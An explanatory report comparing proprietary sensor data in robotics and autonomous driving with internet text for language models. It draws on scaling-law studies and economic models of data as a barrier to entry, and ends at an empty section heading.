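# Proprietary Sensor Data as a Competitive Advantage in Physical AI, Compared with Internet Text for Language Models

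## Sensor data, internet text and the claim of a lasting advantage

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car or a robot. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on the field, adds that feedback from each action has to guide the next one. A robot hand that tightens its grip when it detects a glass slipping meets this definition, but a program that only explains how to pick up the glass does not, even if its explanation is correct. Physical AI systems learn largely from sensor data, meaning recordings from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, touch sensors or motion sensors. These recordings are usually paired with the actions that a driver, an operator or the machine took at the time.

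Makers of language models began with existing text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internet, and no comparable public stock of robot data exists, as Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot*. Companies that build cars and robots therefore record their own data or pay others to do it. Some present this data as a moat, an advantage that rivals cannot copy or buy cheaply enough to make entering the market worthwhile. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the British warehouse-robot company Dexory, credits its growth to a "layer of data that no one else has" in an interview for *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Exclusive data does not by itself create a moat, because a rival may be able to collect its own version cheaply or do without it.

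### What more data buys

The value of a large collection depends on the returns to data, meaning how much performance improves when a developer adds more of it. Researchers describe these returns with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the basic form for data:

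L(D) = (Dc/D)^α

Here L is the error, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and Dc is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α sets the rate of improvement, so multiplying the data by some factor divides the error by that factor raised to the power α. Kaplan and colleagues measured an α of about 0.095 for text, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 6 percent and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 20 percent. Halving the error takes roughly 1,500 times as much data.

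By the same arithmetic, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data would have an error about 24 percent higher than the leader's, and a rival with a hundredth would have an error about 55 percent higher. Those gaps are real, but much smaller than the differences in the amount of data.

The formula holds only while data is the bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they added data but kept model size fixed, and they noted that the curve must flatten before the error reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor to the formula for the error that remains however much data a developer collects, and treats the law as a local fit rather than a universal theorem. Near that floor, extra data helps a leader even less.

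Researchers can't assume that the exponent for text also applies to data from cameras and touch sensors. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts α from how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows and how fast the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it predicts an α of about 0.185, nearly double the older figure. At that rate, the rival with a tenth of the data would be 53 percent worse rather than 24 percent. Sensor recordings have their own statistics, so researchers have to measure α for them separately.

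A model's prediction error can also keep falling after the robot has stopped getting better at its task. In robomimic, a robot-learning study that *Physical AI* describes, the version of a model with the lowest prediction error performed significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often when it ran the task.

### How the two kinds of data differ

Anyone can copy a public web page, so the early makers of language models trained on much the same text. Sensor data is stored on its owner's machines, and outsiders get it only if the owner publishes or sells it. The largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, has only 3,500 hours of demonstrations, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*. Private recordings do reach the market, however. Peng (彭, 2026), in *机器人低质数据泛滥*, a report on the glut of poor robot data, quotes Yao Maoqing,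 chairman of the Chinese data supplier Mifeng, as complaining that some sellers resell their data cheaply after the first sale.

Sensor data and internet text differ more sharply in cost. People wrote most of the internet's text for their own reasons, so a language-model developer pays to gather and clean it but not to produce it. Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely, ties up a robot and an operator the whole time data is being recorded. *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了* (Peng, 2026) cites a manager at a technology company who said that an eight-hour shift often yields one hour of valid data. Wearable capture, which records people who wear cameras or gloves or hold grippers, is cheaper because it needs no robot. Driving logs are cheaper still because a fleet generates them during its ordinary work.

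Text also records exactly what a language model has to produce. A developer hides the end of a passage, the model predicts the next word, and the passage contains the correct answer. A robot has to produce motor commands, but an ordinary video of someone folding a towel doesn't contain them or show how hard the fingers press. Teleoperation logs do contain the commands, and a car's log can record steering and braking alongside the images. Even then, the recording may not show the reason for an action. Peng describes a trial by Mifeng's operators in which a robot learned to pick up a block. When the operator could see the block but it was outside the view of the robot's cameras, the trained model acted correctly about half the time, close to chance. When the operator worked from the robot's view, the model acted correctly every time.

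Robot data is also harder to reuse than text, because a motor command is specific to a body, while any language model can learn from the same sentence. Open X-Embodiment, a project in which 34 laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot, converted the actions into a shared format of seven numbers. *Physical AI* explains that the same seven numbers can still produce different motions on different robots, because the machines use different coordinate frames and control methods. Some of the learning does carry over. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that models trained on several robot types pick up general features of a task instead of one machine's quirks. Poor transfer has a mixed effect on a data owner's advantage, because it makes public recordings less useful to a newcomer but also means that the owner loses the use of more of its own data whenever it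 redesigns its robot.

New hardware is one reason that sensor data becomes outdated. The news in old text becomes outdated too, but most of its information about grammar, arithmetic or history stays useful, and other people keep writing more. An old recording lacks whatever its sensors missed, and nobody can go back and measure it. Yao told Peng that many companies were still recording with single cameras while demand had moved toward stereo and multi-camera views, touch and whole-body motion. A company that keeps collecting data is therefore in a better position than one that merely collected it first.

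### The case for a moat, and the doubts

In the strongest form of the argument, a company holds recordings that no rival can scrape and puts machines to work, starting a data feedback loop in which users produce data, the data improves the product, and the better product draws more users. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) says working robots already feed such a loop at the robotaxi operator Waymo and at Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded. Rivals face what Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, described to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Robots need data before they can do useful work, but they must do useful work to collect that kind of data.

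Fleet size matters most in the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together determine whether a system is safe. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million miles, a fleet that has driven 10 billion miles has encountered it about 1,000 times, while a newcomer with 1 million miles has roughly a one-in-ten chance of having encountered it at all. This is the best reason to value more data even where the scaling formula's curve is flat. Average error weights situations by how often they occur, so a model can get much better at the cases that cause crashes while its average barely changes. Daniela Rus of MIT made a related point in a 2025 debate on whether data will solve robotics. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, she argued that recordings of real tasks capture rare but critical events that hand-built models would miss.

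Skeptics can cite two driving studies in which models learned a lot from a modest amount of data, though neither tests how a vehicle copes with events that occur once in millions of miles. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained models to imitate drivers and found that gains approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that 5,500 hours were enough to train the leading open model for generating driving video, and that data was not yet the bottleneck. The first result comes from a simulator, and the second concerns a model that generates video rather than steering a car.

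Substitutes such as simulation could make a private collection of sensor data less valuable, even if more data keeps improving robots substantially. Humanoid robots already learn to walk mostly in simulation. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it involves friction and contact, which are difficult to reproduce, and most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about using simulation for it. Some roboticists disagree that data is the main thing to compete for. In the MIT debate, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland argued that physical tasks vary without limit and that adding data without an underlying structure risks producing brittle systems.

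Late entrants may also be able to buy what earlier companies had to collect. Peng reports that Mifeng had accumulated 1 million hours of recordings by September 2026 and that the retailer JD.com aims to collect more than 10 million within two years. If suppliers sell good recordings to any buyer, a newcomer can spend its money on the current sensor set-up and not on obsolete ones.

### The 100,000-year data gap

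In the editorial, Goldberg also estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. Lichtenberg later described the 100,000 years as time spent reading text alone, but Goldberg's estimate includes images.

The gap is measured in human reading and viewing time, so it depends on the assumed reading speed as well as the amount of data. Potter puts the training data of today's biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute day and night would need about 114,000 years to read 20 trillion tokens, which is close to Goldberg's figure. A person reading half as fast would need twice as long for the same data. By the same conversion, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens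 would take only about 1,700 years, so the size of the gap also depends heavily on which language model is used for comparison.

Other collections can be converted to years by dividing their hours by 8,760. Half a million hours of manipulation data is about 57 years. Mifeng has recorded close to that much from bare hands alone, and the start-up Generalist reported more than half as much in 2025. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, 10 billion miles of driving, a round number on the scale of Tesla's fleet, is 333 million hours, or about 38,000 years. The table also includes the Waymo driving logs used in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh et al., 2025) and the parcel-sorting data that Ambi gathered over four years.

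| Collection | Hours | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model (Goldberg) | about 880 million | 100,000 |
| 10 billion miles at 30 miles an hour | about 333 million | 38,000 |
| JD.com's two-year target (Peng) | 10 million | 1,140 |
| Half a million hours of manipulation | 500,000 | 57 |
| Waymo driving logs (Baniodeh and colleagues) | about 500,000 | 57 |
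| Ambi's parcel sorting (Goldberg) | about 190,000 | 22 |
| ABC-130K, open robot data (Understanding AI) | 3,500 | 0.4 |

If Goldberg's 100,000 years is taken literally, driving data has reached more than a third of it and manipulation data less than a thousandth. The driving figure is uncertain, because it falls to about 19,000 years at an assumed speed of 60 miles an hour and counts miles driven, whether or not anyone kept the recordings and used them for training. Goldberg extrapolated that a general-purpose robot was 100,000 years away at then-current collection rates to show that the rates had to change. They have changed, though mostly through wearable capture. Mifeng's million hours involve no robot, so they do not close the gap, which Goldberg defined in terms of video combined with robot motion commands.

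### Why an hour is not a fixed amount of data

An hour of reading at 250 words a minute covers 15,000 words, each of which a writer chose. An hour on an empty highway produces more than 100,000 images from a single camera running at 30 frames a second, and nearly all of them resemble the one before. Vision far exceeds text in raw volume. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that by age four a child has taken in vastly more visual information than a language model gets from text, and Scientific American cites his argument in explaining the robot data gap. The ranking reverses when the sources are compared by reading time, but neither reading time nor raw volume measures how much a machine can learn from them.

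Hours of handling data are not equally useful. In EgoMimic, a study that *Physical AI* cites, an hour of recording from a person's own viewpoint produced about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperation. Yao confirmed to Peng an industry story that a company had bought 1 million hours of data and could use only 10 to 20 percent of it. Much of the problem was repetition, because the market had more bare-handed indoor recordings, especially of clothes-folding, than anyone needed.

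Driving and manipulation should be judged separately because they differ in more fundamental ways than the size of their datasets. A car has few controls and mainly has to avoid touching things. Goldberg groups driving with parcel sorting as work in which the objects vary but the task and environment vary little. In general manipulation all three vary, and the robot has to touch objects, so an error of less than a millimeter can make it drop a glass of water. Cars can also collect data on trips people would make anyway, while no general-purpose robot yet does enough useful work to collect data on that scale.

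Driving and manipulation also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and people help out, which is acceptable in a warehouse, but a robotaxi that hit something that often would be taken out of service. The case for a lasting advantage in driving therefore rests mostly on data about rare situations, and the dispute is over how much the next billion miles add. Manipulation is at an earlier stage, and companies are still finding out which recordings help and whether a rival could manage with cheaper ones.

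## Economic models of data as a barrier to entry

Sensor data protects its owner from competitors only if three conditions hold. More data must keep improving the product, even at the leader's scale. Rivals must be unable to get equivalent data. The better product must also win customers whose use of it supplies more data. In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright describe products that fail one of these conditions. A smart thermostat learns a household's preferences so quickly that later data adds little, which helps explain why Nest faces strong competition. The Tokyo start-up VAAK trained its shoplifting detector on 100,000 hours of shop footage, but other start-ups can get similar footage. A smart television collects plenty of viewing data, but people choose televisions for picture quality, not recommendations.

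### Learning from customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, built a formal model of the data feedback loop. An incumbent and an entrant with equal costs compete for the same customers in every period. Customers value each product at

s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value before any learning, N is the number of periods in which the firm has made sales, and f is a learning curve that rises with N until it reaches a ceiling. A firm will sell at a loss today if the data it gains is worth more than the loss. Hagiu and Wright prove that the same firm wins every period, and that its product would create more total value over time than its rival's if it made all the sales, with later value discounted.

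Suppose the two products are equally good before learning. Learning already adds $10 per period to the value of the incumbent's product and can add no more. It adds nothing to the entrant's product in the first period, then $4, then $8, and $12 from the fourth period on. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, the entrant's stream is worth the same as a steady $9.76 per period, and the incumbent wins. If it is worth 95 cents, the entrant's stream is worth the same as a steady $10.84, and the entrant wins even though it starts with no data. An entrant with better sensors or a better algorithm can therefore beat an incumbent with a larger dataset, if investors will fund its losses while it learns.

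In this example, what a firm learns from one customer improves the product for everyone, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. A robotaxi company learns this way if one car's encounter with a dust storm improves the whole fleet. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a robot adapts to one warehouse's shelves. The condition for winning the market is the same in both cases, but within-user learning is less profitable for the winner. Customers know they will lose more by switching as the product adapts to them, so they demand a lower price at the start.

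Within-user learning helps a firm keep its customers but not attract new ones. Hagiu and Wright find the strongest protection where a product learns both within and across users. Customers want to pick the firm that others will pick, because other customers' data will improve the product and leaving later will be hard. This is a true network effect. In a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than the standard kind, in which users value a product directly for its other users.

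### Markets that tip

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a harsher conclusion for entrants. In a conference abstract for the same project, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2016) had listed self-driving cars with search engines and maps as markets of the kind they study. In their model, two firms take turns investing in quality, and customers move toward the better product. Raising quality by an amount x costs a firm

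γx²/2 + βx(1 − D)

D is the firm's share of customers in the previous period, γ sets how fast the cost rises with the size of the improvement, and β sets how much customer data matters. The second term is the cost that data reduces. For the same improvement, this cost is a quarter as large for a firm with 80 percent of the customers as for its rival.

The leader therefore invests more, gains customers and pays less for its next improvement. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, given enough time, almost any initial difference in quality grows until one firm dominates. Both firms then nearly stop innovating. The trailing firm gives up because it knows the leader can match any improvement more cheaply, and the leader then no longer needs to improve.

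This result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the leader would eventually stop improving and the weaker firm could catch up, as long as it kept some customers. Driving safety has such a limit, at zero crashes. A general-purpose robot has more room to improve because its maker can keep adding tasks, so the tipping argument fits it better in this respect. But the model treats data as a free by-product of sales, which is not true for a robot company that pays people to teleoperate its robots.

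Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Competing Bandits*, used simulations to measure how much of a first mover's advantage comes from data. Two firms compete for 2,000 customers who arrive one at a time. For each customer, the chosen firm picks one of ten ways to provide the service and learns whether it worked. Customers choose the firm with the better reputation, measured by its average result over its last 100 customers. In the main experiment, one firm, the incumbent, serves 200 extra customers before the other enters.

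Those customers give the incumbent both data and a reputation. Aridor and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by leaving the early results out of the incumbent's reputation score, and the effect of reputation by keeping the score but erasing what the incumbent's algorithm had learned. They also varied the algorithms. A greedy algorithm always picks the option that looks best so far, while Thompson sampling also tries options that might be better. The table gives the entrant's share of the customers who arrive after it enters, for a set of problems in which many options are either very good or very bad.

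| Algorithms | Incumbent has both advantages | Data only | Reputation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Incumbent uses Thompson sampling, entrant is greedy | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| Both are greedy | 30% | 33% | 33% |

Two firms that start together with the same algorithm would each expect half the market, but a small data lead can be enough for one firm to take nearly all of it. The lead is worth much more if the incumbent used its head start to experiment. By analogy, a robot company gains less from a head start if it spends the time recording one familiar task.

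These lopsided shares also depend on how customers choose. In the model, every customer goes to the firm with the higher score, however small the difference, and a firm that loses its customers stops learning. In another experiment, the firms started together, one using Thompson sampling and the other the greedy algorithm. The firm using Thompson sampling won only about 30 percent of the market, even when Aridor and colleagues extended the contest to 10,000 customers, because its early experiments hurt its reputation. When one customer in ten chose a firm at random, its share of the 10,000-customer contest rose to 76 percent. Warehouse operators that try several robot suppliers would give a weaker supplier a similar chance to keep learning.

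### Diminishing returns and the replies

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2018 that data has diminishing returns, like other inputs. If so, a company with ten times as much data may have only a slightly better product, and the feedback loop between data and product quality weakens as the company grows. Patrick Bajari and co-authors tested how more data affected Amazon's weekly sales forecasts in a 2018 working paper. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon accumulated more weeks of data on it, but the improvements got smaller. Adding more products to the dataset generally did not help.

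In the Amazon study, records of one product did little to improve forecasts for another, which is a reason not to judge a dataset by its total size. The study leaves open whether robots can learn from each other's tasks, because two grasping movements may have far more in common than two products' sales histories. Bajari and co-authors measured forecast accuracy, not whether more accurate forecasts won Amazon any customers.

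Aridor and colleagues' main reply is that Varian, Bajari and others consider a firm learning in isolation, whereas a competing firm's performance today determines how much data it receives tomorrow. The leader can therefore keep a large advantage in sales even when diminishing returns make its advantage in quality small. Hagiu and Wright add that accuracy can be a poor measure of value. A driver-assistance system such as Mobileye's may reach 90 percent accuracy after a moderate amount of driving and need far more to reach 99.99 percent, but the last few points are worth the most because lives depend on them.

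Both replies accept that accuracy improves more slowly as data accumulates, but dispute what this means for competition. Varian's argument is strongest where customers barely notice small differences in accuracy or buy mainly on price, and weaker where a small difference decides who gets the contract or whether a vehicle may operate without a driver.

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, show how increasing and diminishing returns can occur at different stages of a firm's growth. Each firm in their model tries to predict the best way to produce its goods, and each sale generates imperfect data that helps it do so. Better predictions raise quality, which makes it worthwhile to produce more, and the extra sales generate more data. While data is scarce, this feedback loop outweighs diminishing returns. A firm with little data can therefore fall into a poverty trap,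 where low profits make it produce little and low production keeps it short of data. Some firms sell at a loss to escape. The chicken-and-egg problem that Skild's Deepak Pathak described for robots is a trap of this kind.

Returns to data eventually diminish because prediction error cannot fall below zero and some events remain unpredictable. Farboodi and Veldkamp note an exception for data used in research and development, which can sustain growth. Their model is less useful for judging whether a leader can exclude a rival, because it assumes many small firms that can buy data from each other. It does suggest that a lack of data is a larger obstacle for a robot start-up with no working machines than for a driving company with a large fleet.

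### Why owners keep data to themselves

Unlike most physical inputs, such as steel, data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same recording at once. Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that society can therefore gain when many firms use the same data, but that owners may hoard it for fear that a rival will use it to displace them.

In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti use Tesla as their example of data hoarding. They suggest that if drivers owned the recordings from their cars, they could sell them to both Tesla and its competitors. Every company's software would improve, and entering the market would become easier. Drivers would pay more for their Teslas because the company would no longer get exclusive data with each sale, but payments from other companies for the recordings could make up the difference. The example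 probably overstates how much competitors would gain, since those using different cameras or lidar would find the recordings less useful than Tesla does.

*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) presents a model, designed for robots and vehicles, of two firms whose machines become more productive as they generate data. Each firm can learn only from its own machines, or the two can pool their data and both learn from the combined fleet. Pooling makes both firms better off if the market price stays fixed, but it can hurt them if the extra output lowers the price.

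As a simplified example, suppose two firms sell at a price equal to 100 minus their combined output, and pooling data lets each produce a third more with the same machines. If each starts at 15 units, its output rises to 20, the price falls from 70 to 60, and its revenue grows from 1,050 to 1,200, so the firms would share. If each starts at 30 units, its output rises to 40, the price falls from 40 to 20, and its revenue drops from 1,200 to 800, so they would refuse.

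Tong and Manea find that sharing data hurts a firm most when the learning curve is still steep beyond the amount of data one firm can gather alone, and hurts it little when the curve levels off early. Companies therefore have the most reason to withhold data in the markets where it would help an entrant most.

A company's refusal to share its data matters less if rivals can buy a substitute. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) argue that rivals can probably replicate a data advantage wherever a market for data exists. They cite the property site Zillow, which built its business on existing town tax assessments rather than its own customer data. Suppliers such as Mifeng already sell manipulation recordings, so a robot company's private data is a barrier to entry only insofar as those suppliers cannot provide an equivalent.

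### An entrant with a tenth of the data

Under the scaling law, an entrant with a tenth of the leader's data has 26 percent more error if the exponent α is 0.1, and twice the error if α is 0.3. Both values of α are illustrative, and the percentage gaps would be smaller if some of the error could not be removed by adding data.

Now suppose that a regulator or a cautious customer allows no sales until the error falls below a fixed limit. If the leader's error is 1.00 and α = 0.1, the entrant's error is 1.26. At a limit of 1.10, the leader gets the whole market and all the customer data, even though its product is only moderately better. To qualify, the entrant would need 39 percent of the leader's present data, almost four times what it has, and would have to collect the rest without any sales. At a limit of 1.30, both can sell, and if customers care only whether a product meets the limit,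 the leader's extra data wins it no additional sales. The same can happen with α = 0.3, where the entrant's error is twice the leader's, if the limit is 2.10.

Hagiu and Wright find a similar reversal with an S-shaped learning curve, where data adds no value until a firm has collected a minimum amount. While both firms are below that minimum, moving both closer to it increases the leader's advantage, because the leader will cross it first, and now sooner. Once both are on the rising part of the curve, moving both closer to the top reduces the advantage, because the leader has less time left to profit from being ahead.

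A threshold protects the leader for longer if it rises as the leader improves. An entrant can work toward a fixed threshold even while the leader's dataset keeps growing. But if regulators or insurers require every vehicle to be nearly as safe as the best one on the road, each improvement by the leader raises the threshold for everyone else.

Better algorithms could help either firm. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, distinguish two effects of getting more performance from the same data. The access effect lets more firms reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect improves the results of firms that already have plenty of data. The next table applies their argument to the example with α = 0.1, assuming that both firms can use a new algorithm that makes each recording as useful as two. The leader's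 error falls to 0.93 and the entrant's to 1.17.

| Highest error allowed | Who can sell before the new algorithm | Who can sell after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | Both | Both |
| 1.20 | Leader only | Both |
| 1.10 | Leader only | Leader only |
| 0.95 | Neither | Leader only |

Lowering the limit from 1.20 to 0.95 makes the same algorithm create a monopoly instead of ending one. Tucker and colleagues use autonomous vehicles as their example of a product that becomes viable only above a certain level of performance. They add that large firms may gain more from the same improvement because they have more customers to sell it to.

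The result changes if the improvement works like giving both firms the same amount of extra data, which Tucker and colleagues suggest may happen with simulation or training on other sources. If the leader has 100 units of data and the entrant has 10, giving each another 50 cuts the leader's advantage from 10 times to 2.5 times. With α = 0.3, the entrant's error is then 32 percent higher than the leader's rather than twice as high.

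### Aging data and a five-year head start

Old data loses value when the world it describes has changed. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, measured this decline by training a small language model on 100 megabytes of old Reddit posts and testing how well it predicted newer ones. They worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same error. For example, if 50 megabytes of fresh text produced the same error, the old text had lost half its value.

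Valavi and colleagues estimated that the half-life of Reddit data was about 8 years overall, but about 169 years for discussions of history, 13 years for technology, 4.6 years for politics and 3 years for world news. They conclude that where data ages quickly, a continuing flow of it is worth more than a large stock.

Aging of data also hurts the better-informed firm more. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms lose knowledge because what they are trying to predict keeps drifting. If one firm's average squared error is 0.25 and its rival's is 1, the leader's predictions are four times as precise. If a period of drift then adds 1 to both errors, they become 1.25 and 2, and the leader's predictions are only 1.6 times as precise.

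The Reddit half-lives do not apply directly to sensor data. A recording of a road layout may stay useful for decades unless the company changes its cameras. Hagiu and Wright point out that data on rare situations may also keep its value for a long time, so recordings of ordinary traffic could lose value much faster than recordings of near-crashes.

Even if data keeps its full value, a head start shrinks in relative terms. Suppose a leader begins collecting five years before an entrant, and both then collect at the same rate. After the entrant's first year, the leader has six years of data and the entrant has one. After 20 years, the leader has 25 and the entrant has 20. The table shows how much higher the entrant's error is at each point, both in this case and if recordings lose half their value every three years.

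| Years after entry | Leader's data as a multiple of entrant's | Entrant's extra error, α = 0.1 | Entrant's extra error, α = 0.3 | Multiple with a three-year half-life | Extra error with a three-year half-life, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 20% | 71% | 3.6 | 47% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7% | 23% | 1.3 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4% | 13% | 1.08 | 2% |
| 20 | 1.25 | 2% | 7% | 1.01 | 0.2% |

If recordings lose half their value every three years, a firm's collection is never worth more than about 4.3 years of fresh recordings, however long the firm has been collecting. By the time an entrant has been collecting for a decade, the leader's early data has lost most of its value.

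The calculation favors the entrant, however, because a company that starts early usually also has more machines in use. If the leader keeps collecting data ten times as fast, the ratio of its data to the entrant's settles at ten to one, whether or not data loses value with age. The entrant's error then stays 26 percent higher than the leader's if α is 0.1, and twice as high if α is 0.3, until the entrant expands its fleet or finds another source of data.

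## Experiments on how driving models improve with more data

Several companies have measured how much driving models improve with more data by training similar models on larger and larger sets of recordings. Waymo's study is the largest. Two other studies include fitted curves that imply very different gains from ten times more data.

### Waymo's half a million hours

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The models received a simplified description of the scene over the past five seconds instead of camera images. The description included the lanes, the traffic lights, and the position and speed of each road user. The models predicted how eight road users, including Waymo's own car, would move over the next 11 seconds. Each small movement was a token, and the error measured how badly the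 model predicted the next token, as in language models.

The researchers trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. At each of seven computing budgets, they looked for the best compromise between a large model that sees few examples and a small model that sees many. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63, and the best number of examples grew in proportion to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore 4.3 times larger and is trained on 2.8 times as many examples.

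The same exponents imply that making good use of ten times as many examples would require a model 27 times larger and about 190 times the computation, with a range of 100 to 430 times given the published uncertainty. A huge archive is therefore worth much less to a company that can't afford the computation.

For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. Waymo's researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to see a lot of it to learn less common behavior. They suggest collecting more data and choosing better training examples.

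The error followed a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here b is negative and L∞ is the floor. Including the floor made the curve fit significantly better. It may reflect real unpredictability in traffic, but the researchers also list other possible causes, such as overlapping training examples and the sparse description of each scene. Model size, data and computation all grow together along this curve, so it does not show how much ten times more data would help on its own.

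Waymo also tested whether a car can learn from watching others. The researchers removed their own car's path from the training data, then tested how well the models predicted it. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrated driving. A fleet can therefore collect useful training data from the traffic around it as well as from its own driving. A rival might also benefit from filming traffic, but the observed paths in this test came from Waymo's own sensors, so other recordings could be less useful per mile.

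### What ten times more data buys

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, varied the amount of data directly. They worked at NVIDIA, with recordings from more than ten countries, and doubled the training set nine times, from 16 hours to 8,192. Their model was end-to-end, meaning that a single network turned a camera image into a planned path. They measured how far the planned position after three seconds lay from where the human driver actually went. The fitted curve is

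E(h) = 0.543 + 1.358 × h^−0.396

where h is the number of hours and E is the error relative to that of the worst model. The table applies this curve, and a similar one for the share of paths that ended more than two meters off, to successive tenfold increases.

| Increase in training data | Reduction in final-position error | Reduction in paths more than 2 meters off |
|---|---|---|
| 82 to 819 hours | 18% | 29% |
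| 819 to 8,192 hours | 9% | 16% |
| 8,192 to 81,920 hours (extrapolated) | 4% | 8% |

According to this fit, even unlimited driving data would reduce the position error by at most 7 percent from its level at 8,192 hours. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5 percent improvement 273,000. These estimates may be optimistic, because when they fitted the curve to only the smaller datasets, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

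That floor was partly due to the model's small size. When Naumann and colleagues replaced its image-processing network with one about twice as large, the larger model matched the original's best result with about 3,000 hours of data. A rival with 63 percent less data could have caught up by using a larger network, until the leader also adopted one.

An earlier study had found much larger gains. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, assembled ONE-Drive, a collection of 4 million driving demonstrations lasting about 30,000 hours, with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their model used seven cameras and lidar to plan six seconds ahead, and they measured its average distance from the human driver's path. They trained it on six datasets, the smallest with 10,000 demonstrations, and fitted

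Y = 0.6833 × X^−0.188

where Y is the relative error and X the amount of data. Every tenfold increase cuts the error by 35 percent, compared with about 20 percent for text in the work of Kaplan and colleagues. An entrant with a tenth of the leader's data would have 54 percent more error. On Naumann and colleagues' curve, it would have only 10 percent more if the leader had 8,192 hours.

The two results differ mainly in whether the fitted curve has a floor, a level of error that more data cannot reduce. In Naumann and colleagues' results, the error above the floor shrinks by 60 percent with each tenfold increase in data, faster than the total error does in ONE-Drive. Zheng and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, which cannot level off however far it is extended. They also trained every model until it stopped improving, whereas Naumann and colleagues reduced the number of passes through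 the data from 20 for the smallest set to two for the largest. The 35 percent figure therefore summarizes ONE-Drive's results reasonably well up to 4 million demonstrations, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much 40 million would help.

### Matching a recorded path and driving a car

Both curves come from open-loop tests, in which researchers compare a model's planned path with the driver's recorded path. The model never controls the car. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next, so a slight steering error can take the car to a position that no careful human driver would have reached. If the training data has no examples of how to recover from there, the next error is likely to be larger.

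Naumann and colleagues had their models drive a simulated car on two highway routes with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area stopped increasing at around one kilometer, after 256 hours of training data, even though open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Zheng and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in 100 reconstructed scenes. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

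Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, showed that an open-loop score can miss large differences in driving performance. During training, they randomly shifted and rotated the model's frame of reference so that it learned to recover after drifting. Without this step, the share of simulated routes it completed successfully fell from 57 to 34 percent, while its open-loop error, the average distance from the recorded path, rose only from 1.43 to 1.47 meters.

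Waymo's result gives more support to the value of adding data. Its researchers had their models follow a route in 30-second simulations, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As computation increased, failures fell along a curve much like the open-loop one. The researchers argue that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop results and simulated driving because they compared models with different designs, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. This difference cannot explain the plateau that Naumann and colleagues found, because they also kept the design fixed as they added data.

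### Why some models stop improving

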